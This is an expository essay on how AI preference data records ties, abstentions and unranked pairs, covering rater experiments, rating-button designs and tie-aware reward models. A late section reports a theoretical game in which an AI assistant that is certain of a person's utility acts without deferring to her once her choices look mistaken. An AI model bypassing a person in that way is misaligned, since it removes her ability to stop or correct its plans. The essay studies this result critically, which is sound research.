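| €8 | 6 | 0 | 6.7 (accepts 83% of the time) | 0.7 |

A receiver gains most from mixing when accepting and rejecting are evenly matched, so she should pay most for it then. To test this, Ong and Qiu drew one offer for each receiver and asked how much she would pay, up to €2, to replace her yes-or-no answer with her mixed one. Of the 47 receivers who had mixed on the unequal offer drawn for them, 31 (66%) would pay something. The median was 80 cents for the ten who had chosen a probability between 40% and 60%, 20 cents for those who had chosen lower probabilities, and 10 cents for those who had chosen higher ones. Only four of the 49 who hadn't mixed would pay anything.

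The groups are small, but the pattern fits the theory's prediction, and indifference can't explain it. The theory predicts the probabilities themselves less well. With the numbers above, it predicts that the receiver accepts an offer of €2 more than half the time, whereas the median receiver in the experiment always rejected it.

But people who aren't indifferent may pay to randomise for reasons other than indecision. Twenty-two of the 31 people who would pay had originally rejected the offer. The fee let them exchange that rejection for a chance of accepting, so some may have regretted turning down the money. Others may have firmly believed that the punishment should fit the offence. A receiver might think it right to reject a €6 offer three times in ten and a €2 offer nine times in ten. She would pay for that mixture because she liked it best, without being undecided.

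### Two readings of the same coin toss

The receiver who wants the punishment to fit the offence has complete preferences and ranks a mixture above both accepting and rejecting. Expected utility theory excludes this, because the expected utility of a mixture always lies between those of the two options. Many other theories allow it. They assume that preferences are convex, meaning that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two.

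This is close to having no ranking, as the explanation rater's marks show. Over the weights she accepts, the vivid explanation's total rises from 3.6 to 4.4 while the rigorous one's falls from 4.4 to 3.6, so a coin toss between them averages 4.0 at every weight.

Suppose she goes by each option's lowest total. Both explanations get 3.6 and the coin toss gets 4.0, so she has a complete ranking with the toss at the top, and she'd pay a little for it. Now suppose that, with the same marks and weights, she ranks one option above another only when it scores higher at every acceptable weight. She then doesn't rank the toss against either explanation, because each scores higher than the toss at some weights and lower at others. A small fee for the toss doesn't change that, so she might or might not pay it.

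Researchers have therefore drawn opposite conclusions from people's willingness to pay to randomise. Ong and Qiu treat paying as a sign of indecision, because they assume that undecided people go by the lowest score. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate incomplete preferences from a liking for mixtures. According to *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025), in this test *refusing* to pay is the sign of incomplete preferences, because someone with complete preferences who repeatedly mixes must prefer the mixture and so should pay at least something for it.

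Cettolin and Riedl tested the people who had repeatedly chosen the middle option. About half of them behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both descriptions. These shares depend on the assumption that people will pay to randomise if, and only if, they like doing so. But someone who gains only slightly from randomising may not bother to pay for it, and an undecided person who pays to avoid deciding looks like someone who likes randomising.

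### Limits on what a hedger can do

Halevy and colleagues found a test that doesn't depend on a fee. They showed 218 students in Toronto pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. In each round, a student chose how to divide her chances between a bet on the left shape and a bet on the right. She also stated what each bet was worth to her, as a probability of winning the same prize in a lottery.

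She could answer these two questions with a range. If she answered "45% to 55%" for the left bet, she would get the lottery if its chance of winning turned out to be above 55%, and the bet if it was below 45%. If it was in between, a fair draw would decide which she got.

Different kinds of people should answer differently:

- A student who thinks there is a 60% chance that the left shape is larger values the left bet at 60% and the right bet at 40%, and puts everything on the left.
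- An indifferent student values both bets at exactly 50%.
- A cautious student who thinks the chance is somewhere between 45% and 55%, and always assumes the worst, values each bet at 45%. She likes to split her chances evenly between the two bets, because one of them must win and the split gives her exactly a 50% chance. But she gives single numbers and no ranges, because mixing a bet with a lottery doesn't protect her in this way.

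More flexible theories of hedging allow ranges, but only up to a point. If *u*ₗ and *u*ᵣ are the upper ends of a student's ranges for the left and right bets, complete and convex preferences require

$$\frac12\left(\frac{u_l+u_r}{2}+\frac12\right)\ \ge\ \min(u_l,u_r).$$

When the two upper ends are equal, this means that neither can be above 50%. To see why, suppose a student answers "45% to 55%" for both bets, and consider a lottery with a 54% chance of winning. It lies inside both ranges. She therefore finds an even mixture of the lottery and the left bet at least as good as the lottery alone, and the same goes for the right bet. If her preferences are convex, an even mixture of these two mixtures must also be at least as good as the lottery. That combination consists of half the lottery and a quarter of each bet. Since exactly one bet wins, it gives her a chance of

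$$\tfrac12\times 54\%+\tfrac12\times 50\%=52\%.$$

She would have to find a 52% chance of $30 at least as good as a 54% chance of $30, which is absurd. An undecided student can give these answers without believing that. She lets the draw decide because she can't rank the bet and the lottery, so we can't infer that she likes the mixture better.

In 53% of rounds, the answers fitted ordinary expected utility theory. These include 21% in which the student valued both bets at exactly 50%, as an indifferent person would. Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds. These include 23% in which complete and convex preferences could explain the answers, so the student may have been hedging, and about 17% in which such preferences could not explain them.

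The last figure is a cautious estimate of how often preferences were incomplete, since an undecided student can also give answers that a hedger might give. It assumes that students treated the three questions separately and that a mild form of transitivity holds. Confusion is a less likely explanation, because the figures changed little when Halevy and colleagues looked only at students who had answered three easy check rounds correctly.

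These students were undecided because they couldn't tell which shape was larger or settle on a probability. Their values didn't conflict, since they all wanted the money. When two shapes are too similar in size to tell apart by eye, one person can therefore think each is equally likely to be larger and be indifferent between the bets, while another can be unable to rank them.

The method would be hard to apply to chatbot answers. It works because exactly one of the two bets wins, so an even split between them gives a known chance of a known prize. An even split between a frank reply and a consoling one has no such agreed value.

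The company could still sell its raters a coin toss. The summary rater has no reason to buy one, so a purchase would be good evidence against indifference, but it wouldn't show whether the buyer was hedging or undecided. A refusal would reveal even less, because the explanation rater could turn down the toss without having a ranking, and the grief rater might refuse because he cares so much about both values that he thinks it wrong to let a coin decide what a bereaved man reads.

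## What raters mean by a tie or an abstention in AI preference data

Some AI developers let raters say that neither answer is better. How much information this adds to a forced choice depends on the wording of the buttons and on when the instructions tell raters to press them.

### Two buttons in 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early and influential scheme that had separate buttons for a tie and an abstention. The researchers trained software to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one in which better things happened. They could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they were unable to compare them. In training, the researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, but they left abstentions out of their database,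 so abstentions had no effect on the reward model.

The instructions told contractors to click "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In one task, a robot had to keep a pendulum upright. The instructions predicted many ties where the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. Someone who can't see the pendulum is missing information, and she may have no doubt about which clip she would prefer if she could see it. So the choice between "tie" and "can't tell" doesn't match the difference between the summary rater, who thinks either summary will do, and the explanation rater, who has no ranking of her two explanations.

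The instructions also settled some conflicts between values in advance. For a hopping robot, height mattered only if the robots were roughly tied on distance moved to the right, so contractors never had to decide how much height would make up for lost distance. The Atari instructions left more open. In BeamRider, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad, but contractors had to judge how many ships made up for one hit. Contractors were also asked to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. A contractor who understood both clips but still couldn't rank them would probably have clicked "tie" or picked a clip, and either answer went into the training data.

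Christiano and colleagues also ran experiments with a program in place of the contractors. The program chose whichever clip earned more reward in the game and recorded indifference when the rewards were equal. It didn't need a "can't tell" option because it could always compare the two totals. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) follows the same approach with human or synthetic labellers, but has only three labels: the first clip is better, the second is better, or they are equal. A person who can't rank the clips therefore has no separate label to choose.

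### What later schemes offer

Meta's raters for Llama 2, a chatbot released in 2023, had to choose one of two answers and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure" (Touvron and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The last option combines a judgement about the answers, that one is negligibly better, with a report that the rater is unsure. In both cases, the data record one answer as preferred.

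Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena, is a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The site uses these votes to keep a running ranking of chatbots (*Who Defines "Best"?*, 2026), and *Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced the release of 100,000 votes. The site has also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". A visitor who chooses "both are bad" is judging the quality of the answers rather than comparing them. She may still be sure which answer is worse, but she can report only one of these judgements.

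Two more recent schemes also leave unclear why a rater didn't rank a pair, because neither has a separate option for someone who can't compare the answers. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, say that LMArena users can vote for the left answer, the right answer or a draw. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) could call one answer "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two "about the same".

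The table shows which of the three raters from the opening example might press each button. The first two buttons were meant for video clips, but their wording could also apply to chatbot answers.

| Button | Summary rater | Explanation rater | Grief rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tie" (2017: the clips look about the same) | Yes | Only by stretching the wording, since her explanations look very different | Only by stretching it, on a day when honesty and kindness balance |
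| "Can't tell" (2017: confusing or hard to evaluate) | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| "Negligibly better/unsure" (Llama 2) | Yes | Yes, as "unsure" | Yes, as "unsure" |
| "Tie" (Chatbot Arena) | Yes | Yes, for want of a better button | Yes, for want of a better button |
| "Both are bad" (Chatbot Arena) | Only if he thinks both summaries are poor | Only if she thinks both explanations are poor | Yes, if he finds one reply cruel and the other misleading |
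| "About the same" (2026) | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| A or B is better | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Undecided people won't necessarily use a tie button. Gerasimou's gift-card experiment suggests that undecided people who can't postpone a choice mostly select one option, even when they could select both. AI preference data therefore probably record a win for some pairs that the rater hasn't ranked.

### What arena draws record

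Tang and colleagues analysed about 106,000 Arena votes on text chatbots, 24,000 on chatbots that search for information and 30,000 on models that can interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that the two players are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues tested whether this makes sense for chatbots. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the ratings at that point, then repeated this without changing the ratings after draws. Ignoring draws improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though the results to be predicted still included draws. For example, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0% with Elo ratings on the search chatbot votes. Ignoring the same number of votes at random didn't help, so the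 gain didn't come simply from changing the ratings less often.

Next, they had the language model GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the text queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on queries rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings made little difference. Even among the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

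This is good evidence that a draw doesn't mean that two chatbots are equally capable, but their answers may still be equally good. A strong chatbot and a weak one will both say that the capital of France is Paris, and a visitor who calls that a draw is indifferent in the same way as the summary rater. The results for easy and objective queries suggest that a fair number of draws are like this.

But easy queries leave many draws unexplained. If 35% of votes on other queries were draws, a ratio of 1.37 would mean that about 48% of votes on the easiest queries were draws. Draws were about as common as usual at every other level of difficulty, and some of the visitors who declared them may have had no ranking of the two answers or been torn between them. Tang and colleagues' analysis can't identify these visitors because it treats all draws as a single category, whether the visitor found both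 answers excellent or both useless.

The most subjective queries, where visitors can reasonably apply different standards, produced fewer draws. We might expect more if people without a ranking usually called a draw. Tang and colleagues suggest that creative tasks may provoke stronger reactions, but it is also possible that visitors without a ranking simply picked an answer.

A draw can also hide a conflict that the visitor never noticed. *Who Defines "Best"?* warns that such votes tend to reward perceived helpfulness and do much less to ensure honesty, factual correctness and safety. A visitor who compares the frank and consoling replies only on how helpful they seem might call a draw without thinking about honesty.

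### Raters who could defend more than one answer

Many rating tasks give people a fixed set of labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and ask for exactly one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a rater thinks several labels would be reasonable. This can happen because the instructions have more than one valid interpretation. A sarcastic comment might be toxic if "toxic" covers any hostile remark, but not if it covers only abuse.

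Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters give a "response set", which contains every label they find reasonable. Suppose 100 people rate two comments. Everyone thinks either label is reasonable for the first comment, but when they have to choose one, 60 say "not toxic" and 40 say "toxic". For the second comment, 60 people firmly believe it isn't toxic and 40 firmly believe it is. The forced choices are the same for both comments. With response sets, all 100 people accept "toxic" for the first comment, but only 40 do for the second.

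An earlier version of the paper contains a proof that this is a general problem. Even if raters never make mistakes, their forced choices show which labels they find reasonable only if the task specifies what to do when several labels seem reasonable. One way is to add the answer "maybe" for such cases.

Developers often use a language model in place of human raters, and choose the model by how well its ratings agree with people's. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, models chosen using forced ratings performed 31% worse than models chosen using response sets. Part of the reason is that people and models can resolve the same uncertainty differently. If people who would accept either label tend to say "not toxic", and a model that would accept either tends to say "toxic", they will appear to disagree.

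The earlier version of the paper also shows how much can depend on a merged answer. It uses Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people rated for toxicity. From the available data, Guerdan and colleagues could recover three answers: "very toxic", "toxic", and a third that combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". They didn't know how many of the people in the third group would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several assumptions and checked how often each model made the same decision to allow or suppress a comment as the human ratings implied:

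| Share of the third group assumed to accept "toxic" as well | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 6% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The recorded answers are the same in both rows, but the ranking of the two models is reversed in the second. Nobody can tell from the data which assumption is closer to the truth.

Response sets alone would not distinguish the three raters. The explanation rater might mark both "A is better" and "B is better" because each is true under some of the weights she accepts. The grief rater might mark both because he can see the case for honesty and the case for kindness. The summary rater might mark both because he doesn't mind which label the company records.

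### "No opinion" in choice surveys

Economists faced a similar problem before AI developers did. Their surveys ask people to choose between programmes that differ in cost and other features, and some include the answer "no opinion". Economists who treat this answer as indifference can infer that the two programmes are about equally good for that person, while those who treat it as missing data can infer nothing about them.

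In *Split-Sample Tests of "No Opinion" Responses in an Attribute-Based Choice Model*, Fenichel, Lupi and colleagues (2009) gave different groups different answer options, with and without "no opinion". They concluded that offering more than one kind of "no opinion" answer may help to distinguish people who are indifferent from people who are satisficing (giving an easy answer to avoid the effort of choosing).

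So "no opinion" doesn't always behave like indifference, and no single rule for handling it will be right for everyone. Counting every such answer as a tie would include people who hadn't thought about the question, while discarding them all would lose some real ties. Both kinds of people probably press the tie button on a chatbot website, since visitors are unpaid and may not want to read two long answers closely. Neither group includes people like the explanation rater, who has thought carefully and still has no ranking.

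### Changing one's mind or disagreeing with others

Most preference data contain only one answer per person, so an even split may come from people who would answer differently if asked again, or from people with firm and opposite preferences.

Collecting two answers from each person makes it possible to measure the difference. Suppose each rater has her own probability *p* of picking A, and the average of these probabilities is *m*. Two different raters disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). A single rater who sees the pair twice reverses her choice with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over the raters, the two rates are related by

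$$\text{disagreement between raters}-\text{reversals by the same rater}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

where Var(*p*) is the variance of *p* across the raters. If *m* is 50%, two different raters disagree half of the time whatever the cause. If everyone is guessing, people also reverse their own choices half of the time, and the variance is zero. If half of them always pick A and the rest always pick B, nobody reverses. A reversal rate of 10% would fit two equal camps whose members each pick their favourite about 95% of the time.

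A company that can afford 1,000 answers about one pair could therefore learn more by asking 500 people twice than by asking 1,000 people once. But this method assumes that a person's two answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they will look more decided than they are.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had people judge pairs a second time, but their judgments can't be used for this comparison. Each person saw answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, so no two people judged the same pair.

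Pooling also loses information when raters have a tie button. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, note that a margin of two votes can come from a result of 2–0 or 4–2, so the margin doesn't show how many voters were indifferent. That number can affect who wins. The paper compares two versions of a voting rule, one that uses margins and one that counts only the votes on the winning side. Of 22,477 elections, 6,050 had no candidate who beat all the others head to head, and the two versions chose different winners in 9% of those.

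According to Tang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena counts a draw as both a win and a loss when it updates its Bradley–Terry ratings. One visitor who thinks two answers are equally good therefore affects the ratings in much the same way as two visitors with firm and opposite preferences.

### Asking a few more questions

Developers could learn more about what raters mean by a tie by asking follow-up questions after a small sample of ties. If 350 of 1,000 comparisons are ties, asking three more questions about one tie in ten adds only 105 questions. Developers should also follow up on some of the wins, because raters may have picked a winner in many pairs they had not ranked.

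A two-sided improvement test can rule out the simplest version of near-equal value as the explanation for a tie. After a rater calls A and B a tie, they later compare an improved A with the original B, and an improved B with the original A. A language model could write the improved versions cheaply. Researchers have used small improvements to study career choices and other hard choices, but there doesn't seem to be a published test with people who rate chatbots.

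The company can also ask raters to mark the answers on each value separately. The summary rater should give both summaries nearly the same marks for accuracy and clarity. The explanation rater and the grief rater should each give one answer higher marks on one value and lower marks on another. To tell those two raters apart, the company has to ask how much each value matters and how bad it would be to choose wrongly.

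In Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset (2023), raters scored chatbot answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These scores can show that two answers with similar overall marks have different strengths. But they don't measure how much a rater cares about each strength, so researchers would need to ask further questions to identify ambivalence.

Developers could also repeat the pair later, ideally along with a second pair that involves the same two values, to see whether the two answers change together. Of these three follow-ups, only repetition has produced direct evidence on inconsistent choice from people who rate chatbots, and there isn't much of it. The repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM were scores for single answers, not comparisons. In all 75 repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the person had first called one answer better,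 so these repeats don't show how often people would repeat a tie. People may not do so often, since Duffy and Smith's participants hardly ever took the coin toss every time they saw the same pair of lines.

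## How reward models treat ties and unranked pairs

The Bradley–Terry model gives ties a probability of zero. A developer who lets raters mark ties therefore has to extend the model, turn the ties into wins, or leave them out. Each option builds in an assumption about why the rater didn't name a winner.

### Ties as small gaps

Let *d* be A's lead over B in score. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold α to the Bradley–Terry model:

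$$P(\text{A better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\alpha)}},\qquad P(\text{B better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,d+\alpha}},$$

with the remaining probability going to a tie. We can picture a rater whose impression of the lead varies randomly around *d*, and who names a winner only when one answer seems to lead by more than α. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the threshold in this way, as the gap below which a judge can't distinguish the competitors. It is Luce's discrimination threshold with random error added.

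Roger Davidson's model of 1970 uses a constant ν instead:

$$P(\text{A better})=\frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}.$$

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to depend only on their strengths. When A leads by 2, that ratio is about 7.4 to 1 in both the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and Davidson's model, whatever the value of ν. In Rao and Kupper's model, the ratio rises with the threshold α and reaches about 16 to 1 when α is 1.1.

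The two models also disagree about how quickly ties disappear. Suppose we set α and ν so that raters call a tie half of the time when the scores are equal:

| A's lead | Chance of a tie, Rao–Kupper | Chance of a tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% |

But in both models, once the constant is fixed, the chance of a tie depends only on the size of the gap between the two scores. Each tie is therefore evidence that the scores are close, and fitting the model to more ties brings them closer together.

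That is reasonable for the summary rater. The explanation rater might also press "tie" when she can't rank the vivid explanation x against the rigorous one y, and their fitted scores will then be equal. If the improved version x+ scores 4 points higher than x, it must also score 4 points higher than y, so the model predicts that she will rarely call a tie between x+ and y, but she would call one about as often as before. A developer could fit her answers better by raising the threshold for a tie between very different explanations, but the model would still represent her as ranking them and being unable to see the difference.

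Some evidence suggests that these models help in practice. In direct preference optimization, developers train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, adding tied pairs makes the standard version perform worse, while versions based on Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's model avoid the loss. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, but the study had no dataset of ties labelled by people, because such data are expensive to collect. Its results therefore can't show whether people call ties for the reason the model assumes.

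### Half a win each

A simpler method keeps the Bradley–Terry model and counts each tie as half a win for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips. If every comparison of a pair is a tie, the best fit gives the two answers equal scores, just as it does when each answer wins half the time.

When one answer is ahead, half-wins shrink its lead. Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters choose A, 10 choose B and 30 call a tie. With half-wins, A has 75 and B has 25, so A leads by ln 3. These are the leads we get from this one pair by each method:

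| Treatment of the 30 ties | A's lead |
|---|---|
| Half a win for each answer | 1.10 |
| Rao–Kupper model | 1.30 |
| Davidson model | 1.79 |
| Left out | 1.79 |

The right method depends on what the 30 people meant by "tie". If they looked carefully and found almost no difference, it makes sense for their answers to reduce A's lead. If they pressed "tie" to avoid reading two long answers, they told us nothing about A and B, and we should leave their responses out. If they had no ranking of A and B, no value of A's lead describes their preferences.

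### What goes missing with the abstentions

Leaving out abstentions is harmless if they are unrelated to the rater's preferences, such as when the pendulum in Christiano and colleagues' task was off the screen. Leaving them out can give misleading results when people abstain because two values conflict.

Suppose 100 people compare the frank reply to the bereaved user with the consoling one. Thirty prefer the consoling reply, 10 prefer the frank one, and 60 say they can't compare them. If the 60 are left out, the consoling reply wins 75% of the comparisons and scores 1.10 higher, although only 30% of the people asked preferred it. If the 60 had been forced to choose and had split evenly, it would have won 60% and scored 0.41 higher. If they had mostly chosen the frank reply, that lead would have been smaller or reversed.

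Discarding abstentions also changes which pairs the reward model learns from. Suppose raters abstain whenever one reply is more honest and the other is kinder. In the remaining pairs, one reply is at least as good on both values, so any positive weights on honesty and kindness will rank the replies correctly. These pairs therefore give the model little information about how to trade one value against the other. The reward model will still score the frank and consoling replies. If training happens to produce weights of 0.7 on honesty and 0.3 on kindness, and each reply leads by 5 on its own value, the frank reply scores 2 points higher. The model then predicts that people would choose it 88% of the time, even though every rater who saw such a pair declined to choose.

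### Three rates that one scale gets wrong

Forcing people to choose keeps these pairs in the data but creates a different problem. Suppose the explanation rater makes 100 forced choices for each pair among x, x+ and y. She picks x+ over x 95 times, but splits 50–50 between x and y and also between x+ and y.

Lambert describes how developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For the Bradley–Terry model, the best scores are those for which each option's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Here x+ won 145 times, y won 100 times and x won 55 times. If we put y at zero, x+ must be as far above it as x is below. Calling that distance *s*, we need

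$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2s}}+\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}=1.45,$$

which gives *s* ≈ 0.66.

| Choice | Actual rate | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| x+ over x | 95% | 79% |
| x over y | 50% | 34% |
| x+ over y | 50% | 66% |

The fit matches the totals, but all three of its rates are off by about 16 percentage points. It makes the improvement look less reliable than it is, and it shows preferences for y over x and for x+ over y that don't exist.

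More data of the same kind would only confirm these scores, but changing the mix would move them, even if the rater's choice rates stayed the same. If the company collected ten times as many comparisons of x+ with x, the predicted rates would be about 92%, 22% and 78%. The first is nearly right, but the other two are further off than before. A company that mostly tests small edits to the same answer could therefore end up with large, spurious gaps between the scores of very different answers.

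A developer could notice the misfit by comparing predicted and actual rates, if the same pairs came up often enough. But the misfit wouldn't prove that the rater had no ranking, because a rater who has a ranking but finds dissimilar explanations harder to compare could make the same choices.

### Learning two utilities

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose learning several utility functions for one person, similar to the theories in which a set of utilities must agree on a preference. The person may keep more than one option from a menu, and rejects an option only when another is better on every utility function.

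In one simulated example, a person has two utilities. One option scores 9.47 and 3.05, and she keeps only that option when the alternative scores 7.25 and 1.79, which is lower on both. A third option scores 9.10 and 8.88. It is slightly worse than the first on one utility and much better on the other, so she keeps both when choosing between them. Given 100 such choices among 60 options, the learning method recovered two utilities that led to the same choices as the originals.

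Someone may keep both options because the difference between them is below her discrimination threshold. Benavoli and colleagues don't count this as proper incomparability, but her answer for that single pair would look the same as if the options were incomparable. A researcher would need something like the two-sided improvement test to distinguish the two cases.

They then ask what happens if such a person has to name one option. They assume that she combines her two utilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, using a weight that varies a little from choice to choice around an average *t*. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's leads over y on the two utilities, her chance of picking x is approximately

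$$P(x\text{ over }y)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1+(1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right),$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the weight and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The top of the fraction is x's average lead. The bottom acts like the size of her errors, and it grows when one option is better on one utility and the other is better on the other.

We can apply this to the explanation rater's marks, with an average weight of 50% on vividness and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The new image gives x+ an average lead of 0.25 over both x and y. She picks x+ over x almost every time, but over y only about 62% of the time. None of her choices between vivid and rigorous explanations is a mistake, because she never picks an option that is worse on both values, but anyone who assumed that she had one utility would conclude that many of them are.

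### Why apparent mistakes matter

This matters to Benavoli and colleagues because of a game in which an AI assistant can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person who then allows or stops the plan. The assistant wants whatever the person wants. Suppose the assistant is certain that the plan is worth 1 to her and that doing nothing is worth 0. If she never makes mistakes, deferring is also worth 1, so the assistant loses nothing by it. If she wrongly stops such plans 30% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.7, so the assistant should go ahead without asking.

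A person forced to choose between options she can't rank will look error-prone even if she is rational. An assistant that is certain about her utility would therefore act without deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues call the usual way of training on forced preferences "flawed from the start". They prove that when people can report incomparability, neither acting nor doing nothing is better on every utility than deferring to a rational person.

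An assistant that admits some uncertainty may still have reason to defer to a person who seems to make mistakes, so the proof doesn't show that forced choices always lead it to bypass her. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility and 30 noisy preferences each, an assistant that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Ordinary reward models also give one number without a measure of uncertainty, and adding that measure might help as much as adding a button. The button doesn't help with real mistakes. If the person makes them and the assistant is certain about her utilities, deferring is still the worse option.

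### "Incomparable" as a fourth answer

Drago and colleagues work with a button that says so directly. In their scheme, a person compares two sequences of actions and says that the first is better, that the second is better, that she is indifferent, or that they are incomparable. They extend the Bradley–Terry model so that each option has a separate utility for each value. With two values, the four answers get these scores:

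| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2 |
| Second is better | −(Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2 |
| Indifferent | α |
| Incomparable | γ·\|Δ₁ − Δ₂\|/√2 + β |

The probability of an answer is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four answers. The constants α and β set how readily the person answers "indifferent" and "incomparable", and γ sets how sensitive she is to conflict. With a single value and no "incomparable" answer, the model is Davidson's.

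Drago and colleagues simulated a person with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = ½. With those constants, the formula gives:

| First option's lead on each value | First better | Second better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4 and 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 and −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| 4 and 0 | 51% | 1% | 19% | 29% |

Bradley–Terry would predict an even split for both the first and third rows, but here the predictions differ sharply. The last row shows a weakness in the model. One option is better on one value and equal on the other, so it should win easily, but the model predicts "incomparable" 29% of the time. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that this happens because their incomparability score measures how much the two leads differ in size and ignores whether they favor different options.

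Drago and colleagues prove that any model that predicts "indifferent" for equal options and "incomparable" for strong conflicts, including their own, is harder to fit than Bradley–Terry. Leads of 4 and −4 on two values fit the answer "incomparable" well, and so do leads of −4 and 4, but the midpoint, 0 and 0, fits it badly. Because training improves the fit in small steps, it can stop at a solution that no small step improves, even though a better one exists. They also prove a limit on the resulting error. Part of this limit shrinks as data accumulate, but another part is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable", and more data don't reduce it. When there are only two values, they give a procedure that finds the best solution and avoids this second part.

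Another theorem shows that, under their model, the four answers determine the total of a person's utilities if the set of comparisons is rich enough. With two values, the answers also determine the two separate sets of utilities, but not which set belongs to which value or how strongly the values conflict. With three or more values, infinitely many sets of utilities usually fit the answers equally well. If the grief rater cared about honesty, kindness and brevity, we couldn't recover each reply's score on each value from his answers alone.

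The only experiment is a small illustration on a five-by-five grid, with 5,000 simulated comparisons in each of ten runs. With two goals, reaching a corner and staying near the top row, the method recovered both quite well. When the simulated person also wanted to avoid obstacles, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the estimates of the other two goals, consistent with the theorem. The simulated answers came from the same model that the researchers then fitted, so the experiment doesn't test whether people use the word "incomparable" as the model predicts.

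### Unranked or torn?

Neither approach separates incomparability from ambivalence. Drago and colleagues set aside people who can't answer because they lack information or find the question ambiguous, and treat the answer "incomparable" as a sign that values conflict. The grief rater and the explanation rater could both give that answer, but only he is torn.

The size of the conflict does not reliably tell them apart. Larger opposing leads make "incomparable" more likely in the model, so if we again divide the explanation rater's marks by 100, the model predicts that "indifferent" will be her most common answer, even though she still has no ranking. The model has the opposite difficulty with the grief rater's colleague, who cares deeply about both values but always puts honesty first. To fit her steady choice of the frank reply, the honesty utility has to far outweigh the kindness utility,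 which makes her look like someone who cares little about kindness.

In Benavoli and colleagues' approach, the size of a utility difference can't measure ambivalence. Choices determine each utility only up to an order-preserving transformation, so a difference of 5 and one of 0.05 can describe the same choices.

### The case for keeping one scale

In Benavoli and colleagues' game, an assistant that finds its options incomparable remains undecided and takes no action. A chatbot has to send something, because giving a bereaved user no reply, for example, is also a kind of answer. A developer who keeps several utilities therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the remaining options. The obvious rule is to weight the utilities and add them up, but this produces a single scale again.

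A single scale can also misdescribe a person's preferences and still lead to acceptable choices. If the company gives vividness a weight of exactly 50%, it will never publish an explanation when the explanation rater prefers another that was available. Even the badly fitting scores from the worked example avoid this, because they rank x+ above y and y above x, and her only firm preference among the three is for x+ over x. She loses nothing if the company chooses between two explanations based on a preference she doesn't have, as long as she would be content to see either published.

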